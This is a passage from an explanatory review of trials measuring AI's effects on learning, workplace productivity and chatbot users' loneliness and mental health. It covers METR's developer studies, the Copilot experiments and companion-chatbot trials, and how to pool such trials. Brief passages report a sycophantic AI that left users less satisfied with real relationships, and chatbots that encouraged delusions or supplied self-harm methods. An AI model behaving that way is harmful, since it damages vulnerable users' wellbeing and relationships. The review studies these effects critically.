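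This trial handled attrition much better than the one in Nigeria. It enrolled 1,047 students and analysed 770, but the groups' losses differed by only half a percentage point. Of the 277 students lost, 154 were final-year students whom the researchers left out because delays had kept the algorithm switched off for the first half of their shorter course. Leaving them out of both groups shouldn't bias the comparison, but it limits the result to students who got the system as planned. With them included, the effect is 0.11 SD and not statistically significant.

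Students with personalised problems also spent more time on the platform, though they did not complete more problems. In the researchers' analysis, the extra time accounts for essentially all of the gain. They caution that the link may not be causal, but some of the benefit may have come from studying longer.

Chung and colleagues equate 0.15 SD with six to nine months of schooling "by some estimates". They explain in a footnote that they assumed a year of schooling is worth 0.20 to 0.30 SD, the rate in stronger school systems such as Finland's, as a fairer comparison for Taiwan. The World Bank method behind the Nigerian figures has a general benchmark of 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year, which would have made the effect worth up to a full year.

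That was the more cautious choice, but neither rate measures how fast students learn Python. More than half of the students were beginners, who could have answered almost none of the exam questions before the course. If the five-month course raised their scores by one SD, probably a conservative estimate, an extra 0.15 SD would equal 15% of the course, or about three weeks.

The Hechinger Report called the figure of six to nine months an "eye-catching claim" for an after-school course that lasted five months. Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers, repeated the figure in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* but warned that converting the result to months is difficult. The 3.6-point gain needs no conversion and is respectable for a course that changed only the order and difficulty of practice problems.

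## Trials of AI at work

Employers already count hours, finished tasks and customers served, so trials at work rarely have to convert their results into months of learning. These figures are easy to understand, but AI can change what they measure. If a programmer with an AI assistant splits one piece of work into three submissions, the count of finished tasks triples even though the amount of work is the same.

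METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, avoided this problem by having programmers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it.

### METR's trial with open-source developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers recruited from large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average and earned $150 an hour in the trial. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

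The unit of assignment was therefore the task. Every developer worked under both conditions, so an unusually fast developer did not favour either one. The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden. The researchers estimated the effect with this regression:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta A_i + \delta \log F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T$ is the time that task $i$ took, $A$ equals 1 if the developer could use AI, and $F$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The forecast serves as a pre-test. On average, tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer, but developers had expected those tasks to be slightly harder. After adjustment for the forecasts, AI made tasks take 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

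The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a cut of 39%, and experts in machine learning a cut of 38%. An employer who relied on a staff survey would have concluded that AI had saved time.

The developers timed themselves and knew when they were using AI, which would normally be a serious weakness. But they thought AI was helping, so any bias from that belief should have made work with AI look faster. For tasks with screen recordings, the recordings showed a 25% slowdown and the developers' own times showed 24%.

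Unfinished tasks don't explain the result either. Developers failed to complete seven tasks with AI forbidden and six with AI allowed, and they deliberately dropped another 24, most often because the task proved too hard. Developers who left nothing unfinished had a slowdown of 21%. Developers also didn't always follow the random assignment. In the recordings the researchers examined, they used no AI in 16% of the tasks where it was allowed, and used it in 3 of the 54 where it was forbidden. Scaling up the 19% slowdown to account for this gives roughly 25% on tasks where developers used AI because the assignment allowed it.

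Becker and colleagues found evidence for several causes of the slowdown. The developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The researchers warn against extending the result to new projects, unfamiliar code or better models. Coding tools have changed so much since early 2025 that the 19% figure is weak evidence about current tools, and the gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured is the more lasting finding.

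### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call the data an unreliable signal of AI's current effect, mainly because of which developers and tasks were missing from the trial.

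More developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. METR had also lowered the pay to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% told METR they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

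All of this happened before the coin toss, so the comparison is still fair for the tasks that developers submitted, but it leaves out the rest of their work. If $w$ is the share of their work that they withheld, measured in the hours it would take without AI, the change in time across all their work is roughly

$$\Delta_{\text{all}} = (1-w)\,\Delta_{\text{submitted}} + w\,\Delta_{\text{withheld}}$$

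If the new developers withheld a quarter of their work from the trial, and AI would have halved the time that work took, AI would save them 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 50%, or 15.5%, of their time overall. This is almost four times the trial's estimate of 4%.

METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound. This depends on developers being right about where AI helps most. If AI made no difference to the withheld work, the true saving in the example would be 3%. The first trial showed that developers can be badly wrong about AI's average effect on them, though they may still know which tasks suit it better. So the trial probably understates the saving, by an unknown amount.

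After the coin toss, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If they gave up on the hardest, those they finished would be unusually quick, which would again make AI look worse. Developers who used AI agents also struggled to report how long tasks took, because they often worked on something else while the agent was running.

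In February 2026, METR thought that AI probably sped developers up more than it had a year earlier, but that its trial was very weak evidence of how much more. It has considered randomly assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Developers could then no longer choose tasks to suit the assignment, but those who might lose AI for every task would have even more reason to refuse to take part, and the trial would have far fewer units to randomize.

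A survey avoids the refusals but relies on people's beliefs. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value and speed of their work. The median answer was 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording, and 3 times for speed. METR suspects some of these answers are too high. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 result, gave lower answers than any other subgroup.

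Another approach is to give everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by two staff researchers, randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same model-training script. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody had to give up AI, which removed the main reason for refusing to take part. But the pilot compares two models on one task, and it does not measure how fast people would have been without either.

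### Three company experiments with a coding assistant

Companies can run larger trials, because they decide who gets the software. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed experiments at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer in 2022 and 2023. All three tested an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Microsoft owns Copilot and employs two of the researchers.

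Microsoft assigned some developers individually and others in teams, while Accenture assigned only individuals. The manufacturer eventually gave everyone Copilot but randomly chose which teams got it first. The main outcome was the weekly number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before accepting.

Developers were slow to start using Copilot. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks. Reminder emails five months later raised the figure to 42.5%, but in April 2023 the company gave the comparison group access too, because its members had started asking for it. The trial lost its comparison group just as many developers in the other group were beginning to use Copilot.

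| Company | Developers analysed | Effect of the offer on pull requests | Estimated effect on adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +4% (±8) | +27% (±25) |
| Accenture | 316 | +9% (±19) | +18% (±37) |
| Manufacturer | 3,030 | – | +54% (±84) |
| Combined | 4,867 | +5% (±7), first two only | +26% (±20) |

The widely quoted figure from this study, 26%, is a treatment-on-the-treated effect. The intention-to-treat effect is about 5% and not statistically significant. A manager deciding whether to offer Copilot in 2022 would have needed the intention-to-treat effect, although Cui and colleagues reasonably point out that adoption rose later.

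The intention-to-treat estimate covers only the early weeks. The 26% estimate for adopters also includes later weeks, and it gives the most weight to weeks when the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot. These differences matter because scaling up the intention-to-treat effect could not by itself have made it significant. Over the early weeks alone, the combined effect on adopters is 20% and not significant. The weighting is sensible, since weeks when both groups had Copilot provide little information about its effect. But the companies had not pre-registered the experiments, so readers cannot compare the weighting with an earlier plan.

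Accenture had also abandoned an earlier experiment after laying off 42% of the participants. The layoffs affected both groups about equally, but Microsoft didn't record all Copilot use among the 204 developers who remained. The estimate for those developers was very imprecise, at −39% (±72). Including their data lowers the combined effect from 26% to 21%.

More pull requests do not necessarily mean that developers produced more useful software. Becker and colleagues note that in studies of this kind, AI can lead developers to split the same work into smaller pull requests. Reassuringly, reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of changes after developers adopted Copilot, but at Accenture the share of builds that compiled without errors fell by 17%.

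### Microsoft 365 Copilot at 66 firms

Office workers produce less that a computer can count, so a second Microsoft trial measured how they spent their time. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm randomly gave about half of its participants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside programs such as Outlook, Teams and Word. Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms, and three of the four researchers work for the company.

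Two more firms had agreed to take part but never carried out the random assignment, so the researchers left them out. Five others ended the experiment before the planned 24 weeks were up. Losing a whole firm removes workers from both groups, as with the schools in the Khanmigo trial.

About 90% of the workers with a licence used Copilot at least once, but the average worker used it in 41% of the weeks. Firm averages ranged from 6% to 75%. A worker's firm predicted use much better than their industry or how much they had previously emailed and met. Training and management may explain the differences between firms, as they seem to between schools.

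Workers with a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, with a margin of error of about 0.4 hours. The average before the trial was 11.7 hours. They answered about as many conversations as before. Time in meetings did not change on average, but an earlier analysis, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), found equal numbers of firms with significant increases and significant decreases. Real changes at individual firms may therefore have cancelled out in the average.

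The abstract gives more prominence to a saving of 3.6 hours for people who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks. This number is probably too high, because the calculation counts any time that occasional users saved as time saved by regular users. If half of the licence holders were occasional users who saved 30 minutes a week, the regular users saved about 2.9 hours.

The trial does not show whether the firms got more or better work out of the hours saved. To protect privacy, the researchers did not see the content of any email or document. The software measured email time from when people opened messages in Outlook, so someone who read a Copilot summary and then spent ten minutes thinking about it outside Outlook would appear to have saved time.

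### Staggered rollouts

Firms often introduce software to one group at a time, so the people still waiting can serve as a comparison. The rollout is a quasi-experiment if managers choose the order, but if the order is random, as it was at the electronics manufacturer, it is a randomised trial until the last group gets the software.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known workplace study of generative AI, used data from 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat. A tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3 suggested replies, which the agents could edit or ignore. Managers chose which agents got the tool and when they were trained to use it.

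The agents managers chose to receive the tool were already solving 2.0 problems an hour before they got it, compared with 1.7 among those who never got it. After receiving it, they solved 2.5. Comparing 2.5 with 1.7 would suggest a gain of 47%, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a gain of 15% when they compare each agent with the same agent's earlier performance and adjust for experience and the time of year.

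As in the 19-university trial, this removes constant differences between agents, but not differences in how fast they were already improving. If managers had sent agents for training just as they were getting better, the tool's estimated effect would include that progress. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Only two people ran the training, so their schedules partly determined the dates, and managers staggered training within each team to avoid disrupting the service. Productivity also jumped in the first month with the tool and stayed up, which doesn't look like gradual improvement.

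The company had run a small randomised pilot with about 50 agents. The researchers had no information on who was in its control group, so they compared the agents who got the tool with all the others, which loses the benefit of randomisation. Their main outcome is also missing for many agents, because subcontractors did not consistently record whether a problem was solved.

Even a well-measured gain for individuals may not reach the firm's customers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), another quasi-experiment, used differences in when 718 firms adopted AI coding tools to estimate the tools' effects. Coding productivity rose, but software output and employment changed less than that rise would suggest. With AI agents, colleagues took longer to review code and sent more of it back for revision, which a trial would miss if it measured work only up to the pull request.

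### What happens to the workers

A worker can become more productive with AI and less capable without it, just as a student's scores with and without assistance can diverge. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI adoption are much better at showing how people use their existing skills than whether they are forming new ones.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) examines this question in programming, comparing people who learn a new library (a package of ready-made code) with and without AI. It is a short learning experiment, not a trial of a deployed product. It can isolate AI's effect on a first encounter with unfamiliar code, but employees use the same tools for months, get corrections from colleagues and have their own reasons to learn. A longer trial would be needed to show whether an early loss would last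 under those conditions.

The customer-support study has some evidence from a real workplace that agents learned from using an AI tool. When the tool failed, agents who had been using it still worked faster than before they got it, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. The failures were accidental, which strengthens the evidence, but the comparison still depends on managers' choices about who got the tool. Agents may also have gained most where the tool's suggestions reflected what their best colleagues already knew.

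Customers were more polite to agents with the tool, and fewer agents quit, particularly among the newer ones. These effects are good for the workers, but the lower turnover complicates the analysis because it changes who remains in the data. In the Microsoft 365 trial, access to Copilot cut time spent on email outside working hours by about 18 minutes a week. Dillon and colleagues cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found no measurable effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours worked.

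### Compared with trials in schools

Workplace trials often have the advantage of more units. The Microsoft 365 trial assigned thousands of workers individually, while the Maryland trial had only 30 instructors to assign. Employers' software also records output and use automatically, so workers don't have to show up for a test, and researchers can see who didn't use the product.

Workplace trials are weaker at explaining who is missing from their data. Cui and colleagues list how many developers they excluded at each company but not which group those developers came from, so readers cannot apply the What Works Clearinghouse's attrition limits. Employers also tend to give the comparison group the product when it asks, as Microsoft did. In both Microsoft trials, the company selling the product also supplied the data, a conflict of interest that education reviewers try to limit by requiring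 independent tests.

The biggest omission is unassisted performance. The company trials measured what people did with the software available, and only the customer-support study looked at what they could do when it failed. An employer could measure this by switching the assistant off on a few randomly chosen days, though METR's experience suggests that some staff would object.

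## Trials of chatbots and wellbeing

Researchers have to ask people how lonely they feel, because software can't record loneliness as it can time spent on email. They usually use a questionnaire such as the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which includes items like "I am no longer close to anyone". Self-reports suit this outcome, but participants know whether they were given a chatbot, and their expectations of it can affect their answers.

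Lonely people may seek out chatbots, so users could be lonelier than non-users even if chatbots were harmless. To show that a chatbot makes people lonelier, more dependent or better off over time, researchers need to randomly assign some people to go without it and ask everyone the same questions before and after. They also need to follow people for months, because friendships lapse slowly. The main trials meet only some of these conditions.

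### The OpenAI and MIT Media Lab trial

In the best-known of these trials, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Four of the eleven researchers work for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

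The paper's first version (March 2025) reported some differences between the conditions, but the revised version (October 2025) reports no significant effects of mode or conversation type. With about 327 people in each mode, the margin of error for the difference between two modes is roughly ±0.15 SD before any adjustment for starting scores, so modest differences could exist.

Everyone in the trial used a chatbot. Let $h$ be the effect on loneliness that all versions of ChatGPT share, and $v$ the extra effect of a particular mode. The difference between voice and text is then

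$$(h + v_{\text{voice}}) - (h + v_{\text{text}}) = v_{\text{voice}} - v_{\text{text}}$$

The shared effect $h$ cancels out when the groups are compared. The groups would look alike whether every version made people 0.2 SD lonelier or 0.2 SD less lonely. Comparing participants with their own earlier answers doesn't recover $h$ either, because four weeks of ordinary life also changed their answers. The trial can inform a choice between voice and text, but it can't show whether ChatGPT is harmful or harmless.

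### Why heavier use is not a dose

Fang and colleagues found that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. This may not be a dose effect, because the researchers randomly assigned only the version and the topic, and participants decided how long to chat.

Suppose the chatbot has no effect at all. Twenty of 100 participants go through a break-up in the second week, chat for 15 minutes a day while everyone else chats for 5, and finish the month 0.5 SD lonelier. If $\tau$ is the true effect of a minute's daily use, $U$ is use, $B$ marks a break-up and $\gamma$ is the break-up's effect, a regression of loneliness on use gives

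$$\text{slope} = \tau + \gamma\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(U,B)}{\operatorname{Var}(U)} = 0 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$$

Each extra minute of chatbot use a day seems to add 0.05 SD of loneliness, but the break-ups account for all of it. Adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't remove this bias, because the break-ups came later. The bias can also hide harm, for instance if sociable people chat more because they enjoy any conversation.

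Longer studies without random assignment have the same problem. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month study of adults in four countries in which loneliness appeared to be both a cause and a result of turning to chatbots for company. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and contacted them again about a year later. Only 439 replied, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers adjusted statistically for the 743 who didn't reply, but the adjustment relies on assumptions about how those people fared.

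To measure how time spent with a chatbot affects wellbeing, researchers would have to assign that time, for example by asking some people to chat for 5 minutes a day and others for 30.

### A trial that assigned the chatbot's warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned participants to different levels of chatbot friendliness rather than different amounts of use. Their trial, run with the UK AI Security Institute, enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to a version of Meta's Llama model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

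The researchers controlled the model's manner with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activations while it writes. Adding the vector made the replies warmer and more like a friend's, and subtracting it made them colder and more formal. The researchers randomized which of five strengths each person got, whether the person discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

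In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. People with a warm version reported 6 points more sadness when each week's conversations ended, and at the end of the month they were more inclined to seek AI companionship. Attachment was highest with a moderately warm version, and the warmest put some people off. Because people were randomly assigned a level of warmth, this dose-response curve can be read as causal.

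The warm versions still made no detectable difference to mental health. Compared with cold versions, their effect was 0.00 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) on emotional health and 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) on social health, which combined loneliness and social connection. About 90% of participants finished, and attrition did not differ between the groups. This is strong evidence that a chatbot's warmth matters very little to the wellbeing of the average adult who chats with it for a few minutes a day for a month.

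Kirk and colleagues also conclude that four weeks of AI use brought "no discernible benefit to psychosocial health". That conclusion requires a comparison with people who didn't chat, but the study did not randomly assign anyone to such a group. Instead, the researchers used a second study, in which 1,506 people had one session and answered questions a month later. They acknowledge that people who sign up for 21 sessions may differ from people who sign up for one. In this comparison, participants who had debated policy every day finished with better emotional health than the single-session group, while those who had discussed their feelings did not. The randomised comparison between topics showed a similar pattern, with emotional health 0.06 SD lower after personal conversations.

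To measure dependence, the researchers counted people who grew sadder about the conversations ending while liking the model less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. They call 23 the "number needed to harm", but the pattern is based on slider ratings and is not a diagnosis of addiction. Sadness also rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model.

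A flattering chatbot may affect how people see their friends before it affects their mental health. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* that after three weeks with an AI that readily affirmed their views, users were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. They had also become nearly as likely to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. Kirk's warmer models were also more sycophantic, but the broader measure of social health didn't change.

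### Chatting compared with doing something else

Several trials included a control group that had no chatbot or was not told to use one. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to spend 10 minutes a day either using the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. After 21 days the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health.

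Attrition was about 13% in the Replika group and 17% in the other group, which would be within the What Works Clearinghouse's limits. But only 155 people completed the study, giving a margin of error of roughly ±0.3 SD, so it could have missed a noticeable increase in loneliness caused by the companion.

Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also said it had affected their relationships more. Guingrich and Graziano consider this perception a possible mechanism, but the study did not randomize how humanlike the chatbot seemed. Word game players who attributed more of a mind to the games also reported a larger effect on their relationships, though the link was weaker. This suggests that some people may give high answers to both kinds of question.

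Trials that measure loneliness right after a conversation tend to report more favourable results. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that loneliness fell during each day's chat and declined gradually over a week. They note that participants may have found the study's daily check-ins themselves caring.

In Li, Folk and colleagues' *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026), 296 first-year university students did one of three daily tasks for two weeks. They texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted another student picked at random, or wrote a short journal entry. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that loneliness fell only among students who texted a person, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal. Part of that benefit may have come from students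 becoming friends and meeting up later.

In the largest trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The others carried on as usual. Those asked to chat became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that those asked to chat also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

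The researchers filed their plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, in January 2026, before the trial began. If nearly everyone answered the final survey, the margin of error would be about ±0.04 SD. The small trials could easily have missed an effect that this one detected, so their null results don't contradict it. But at this sample size, even an effect too small to notice can be statistically significant.

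The French comparison group also had no daily task. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that a conversation with AI may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", but thinking about one's problems every day might do that without AI. A comparison group that kept a diary would have separated the effect of talking to AI from that of daily reflection. The result concerns asking people to confide in AI daily, which is quite different from using it for practical tasks such as planning a holiday.

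### Taking AI away from people who use it

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning them to stop for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers checked ChatGPT histories for messages sent from other devices.

People in the 14-day group became less lonely relative to the one-day group, by 0.10 SD (95% confidence interval roughly 0.01 to 0.19). They also reported interacting with more people in person. Their emotional state and general wellbeing did not change detectably. Most had used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, and some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI.

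Attrition is a serious weakness here. In the main study, 14.1% of the 14-day group did not complete the final survey, compared with 25.7% of the one-day group. Overall attrition was 20%, and at that rate the Clearinghouse allows a gap between groups of 5.4 percentage points under its cautious boundary and 10.0 under its optimistic one. The actual gap of 11.7 points exceeds both. Payment probably contributed to the gap, since the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus for complying and the one-day group only $5.71.

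Under the Clearinghouse's model, the possible bias is 0.06 to 0.09 SD in either direction, almost as large as the effect. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for starting loneliness and used partial data from people who left early, so the real bias is probably smaller. A separate analysis that gave more weight to participants resembling those who left produced a similar estimate.

The researchers ran another survey two weeks after everyone could use AI again. Among the 442 who answered, the 14-day group was 0.16 SD less lonely. By then, ChatGPT logs showed no significant difference in use between the groups, though fewer participants shared them. Two weeks without AI may have restarted some friendships, but attrition was still badly uneven, and 0.16 is not clearly different from 0.10.

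In this trial, the people who had used AI most each day did not gain the most from stopping, although they should have if minutes with AI caused loneliness. Those who had had an account for longer did gain more, which might reflect more settled habits or chance. Because all participants had agreed to stop for $40 a week, the people most attached to AI are probably missing from the sample, much like METR's programmers who refused to work without it.

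Two weeks off and two weeks of follow-up are still short. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial of the wellbeing app Flourish with American college students, which is long for this field. All of these periods are much shorter than the year or more that many people have already been using chatbots.

### Therabot and the waiting list

Loneliness trials mostly study ordinary users, but *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) studied 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. It tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to treat mental illness. Participants were recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms and randomly assigned to get Therabot straight away or join a waiting list.

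The treatment lasted four weeks, with daily prompts to use the app. Users spent more than six hours with it on average, so the trial did not have the problem of low use seen with Khanmigo. The researchers measured symptoms after four weeks and again after eight.

Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that Therabot users had average reductions of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in eating-disorder concerns. These figures compare users with their own earlier scores, but people often join a trial when they feel especially bad, and many improve without treatment. By week eight, depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points in the Therabot group and by 4.2 in the waiting-list group, so the effect was 3.7 points, a little under half of the fall that Dartmouth cites.

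An effect of 3.7 points is still large, but the waiting list may have inflated it. People who expect treatment in two months may put off seeing a doctor or trying another app. Suppose depression scores would fall by 4 points among people left to find their own help, but by only 2.5 among people told to wait. If chatbot users' scores fall by 6 points, the chatbot's effect is 3.5 points compared with waiting and 2 points compared with finding other help.

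Expectation and attention can also add to the difference. Therabot users knew they were getting a treatment and received daily prompts, while people on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing yet. In this example, if a friendly app with no therapeutic content would have lowered scores by 5 points, the therapy itself would account for only one point.

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments alone. This design is more informative because it tests whether the therapeutic features add anything to a general chatbot. With about 62 people per group, however, the margin of error is around ±0.35 SD.

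The Therabot trial also had small groups, averaging 35 people with the app and 35 on the waiting list for each of three clinical conditions. Losing three or four people from one of these groups would raise its attrition by about ten percentage points. People on the waiting list got the app after eight weeks, so the trial can't show whether the improvement lasted.

### Harms too rare for a trial to see

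Average wellbeing in a trial can stay the same even if a few users are seriously harmed. Kirk and colleagues cite reports of mental health crises and lawsuits over the deaths of young chatbot users. If such harm happens to one user in 10,000, most trials will include no cases.

Suppose a trial follows $n$ people and none of them has a crisis. If the true risk is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^n$. The highest risk that is still compatible with it, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

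$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By statisticians' rule of three, finding no cases among 1,000 users is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. Hedrih cites estimates that more than a billion people use generative AI, so a rate of 3 in 1,000 would mean more than three million cases.

The table applies the rule to trials of different sizes, assuming that each recorded no case of some severe harm:

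| Trial | People assigned to chat | Highest compatible rate, per 1,000 | Chance of seeing any case if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz and colleagues | About 105 | 28 | 1% |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 3.0 | 9% |
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,996 | 1.5 | 18% |
| Fréget and colleagues | About 6,180 | 0.5 | 46% |

These limits apply only to people like the participants, and only for the length of time they took part. The risk outside a trial could be higher, because researchers take precautions that ordinary products may lack. Participants in Kirk's trial could end any session with a button that alerted the team, and Dartmouth's researchers warn that generative AI can be dangerous for people in a crisis if no clinician is watching.

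Even if a participant had a crisis during a trial, that would not show that the chatbot caused it. If a crisis normally happens to 1 person in 10,000 during the study period and chatbots double that rate, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

Case reports can reveal a danger long before that. A doctor or a court can read the messages and see whether a chatbot encouraged a delusion or supplied a method of self-harm. A case is more persuasive if the symptoms began after heavy use, eased when the person stopped and returned when they started again. But case reports have no comparison group and don't show how many users were unharmed. If 2 in 10,000 adults have a first psychotic episode each year, 200,000 of a billion users would have one even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would have long chat histories.

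Population data can supply the missing numbers. With consent and privacy safeguards, researchers could link usage records to hospital records and compare each person's weeks of heavy use with their other weeks. This removes the effect of lasting differences between people, but early illness may itself lead someone to chat more. Outages and sudden changes to a model help with this problem because users don't choose when they happen.

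AI companies could run trials with 235,000 people per group, since that is a small share of their users. When a company introduces a new safeguard gradually, it could randomly choose which users get it first, then compare rates of crisis in the two groups until everyone has it.

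## What reviews and meta-analyses add

Most of the trials described so far are too small or too narrow to settle much alone, so researchers combine them. A systematic review collects every study that meets stated rules and describes their results. A meta-analysis also averages their effect sizes.

### How pooling works

The pooled effect is a weighted average. If study $i$ has effect size $d_i$ and standard error $s_i$, then

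$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

Here $\tau$, the heterogeneity, is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies. If every study tested the same thing on similar people, $\tau$ would be zero and the estimates would differ only by chance. Studies of ChatGPT differ in what students did with it, how long they had it and which test they took, so $\tau$ is large.

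Suppose a study of 50 students finds an effect of 0.90 SD and a study of 800 finds 0.10. If the true effect is the same in both settings ($\tau = 0$), the small study gets 6% of the weight and the average is 0.15. If true effects vary across settings with a standard deviation of 0.4 ($\tau = 0.4$), it gets 41% and the average is 0.43. The shift in weight is sound because, when effects vary, even a huge study is informative only about its own setting. But it gives small, weak studies their greatest influence in the literatures where results are most scattered.

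The confidence interval around $\hat\mu$ shows how precisely the average is known. A school that wants to know what might happen in its own classrooms needs the prediction interval, which covers the likely true effect in a new study. It runs from about $\hat\mu - 2\sqrt{\tau^2 + SE^2}$ to $\hat\mu + 2\sqrt{\tau^2 + SE^2}$, where $SE$ is the standard error of the average.

Averaging studies cancels chance errors, which go in both directions, but not errors that the studies share. If every study overstates the effect by 0.3 SD because the AI group could use ChatGPT on the final test, the average of 500 such studies is also 0.3 SD too high, with a very narrow margin of error.

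### The ChatGPT meta-analyses

*Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 articles, mostly about university students, and pooled 62 of them. Wang and Fan (May 2025) covered 51 studies and reported the largest effect of all the reviews. *A Meta-Analysis of ChatGPT's Influence on Learning Achievement* (Doo and Park, 2026) used 22 publications. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) covers generative AI in mathematics and repeats its analysis every two months. Its November version drops two studies that earlier versions included.

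| Meta-analysis | Studies pooled | Average effect on learning or performance, in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 62 | 0.70 |
| Wang and Fan (retracted) | 51 | 0.87 |
| Doo and Park | 22 | 0.57 |
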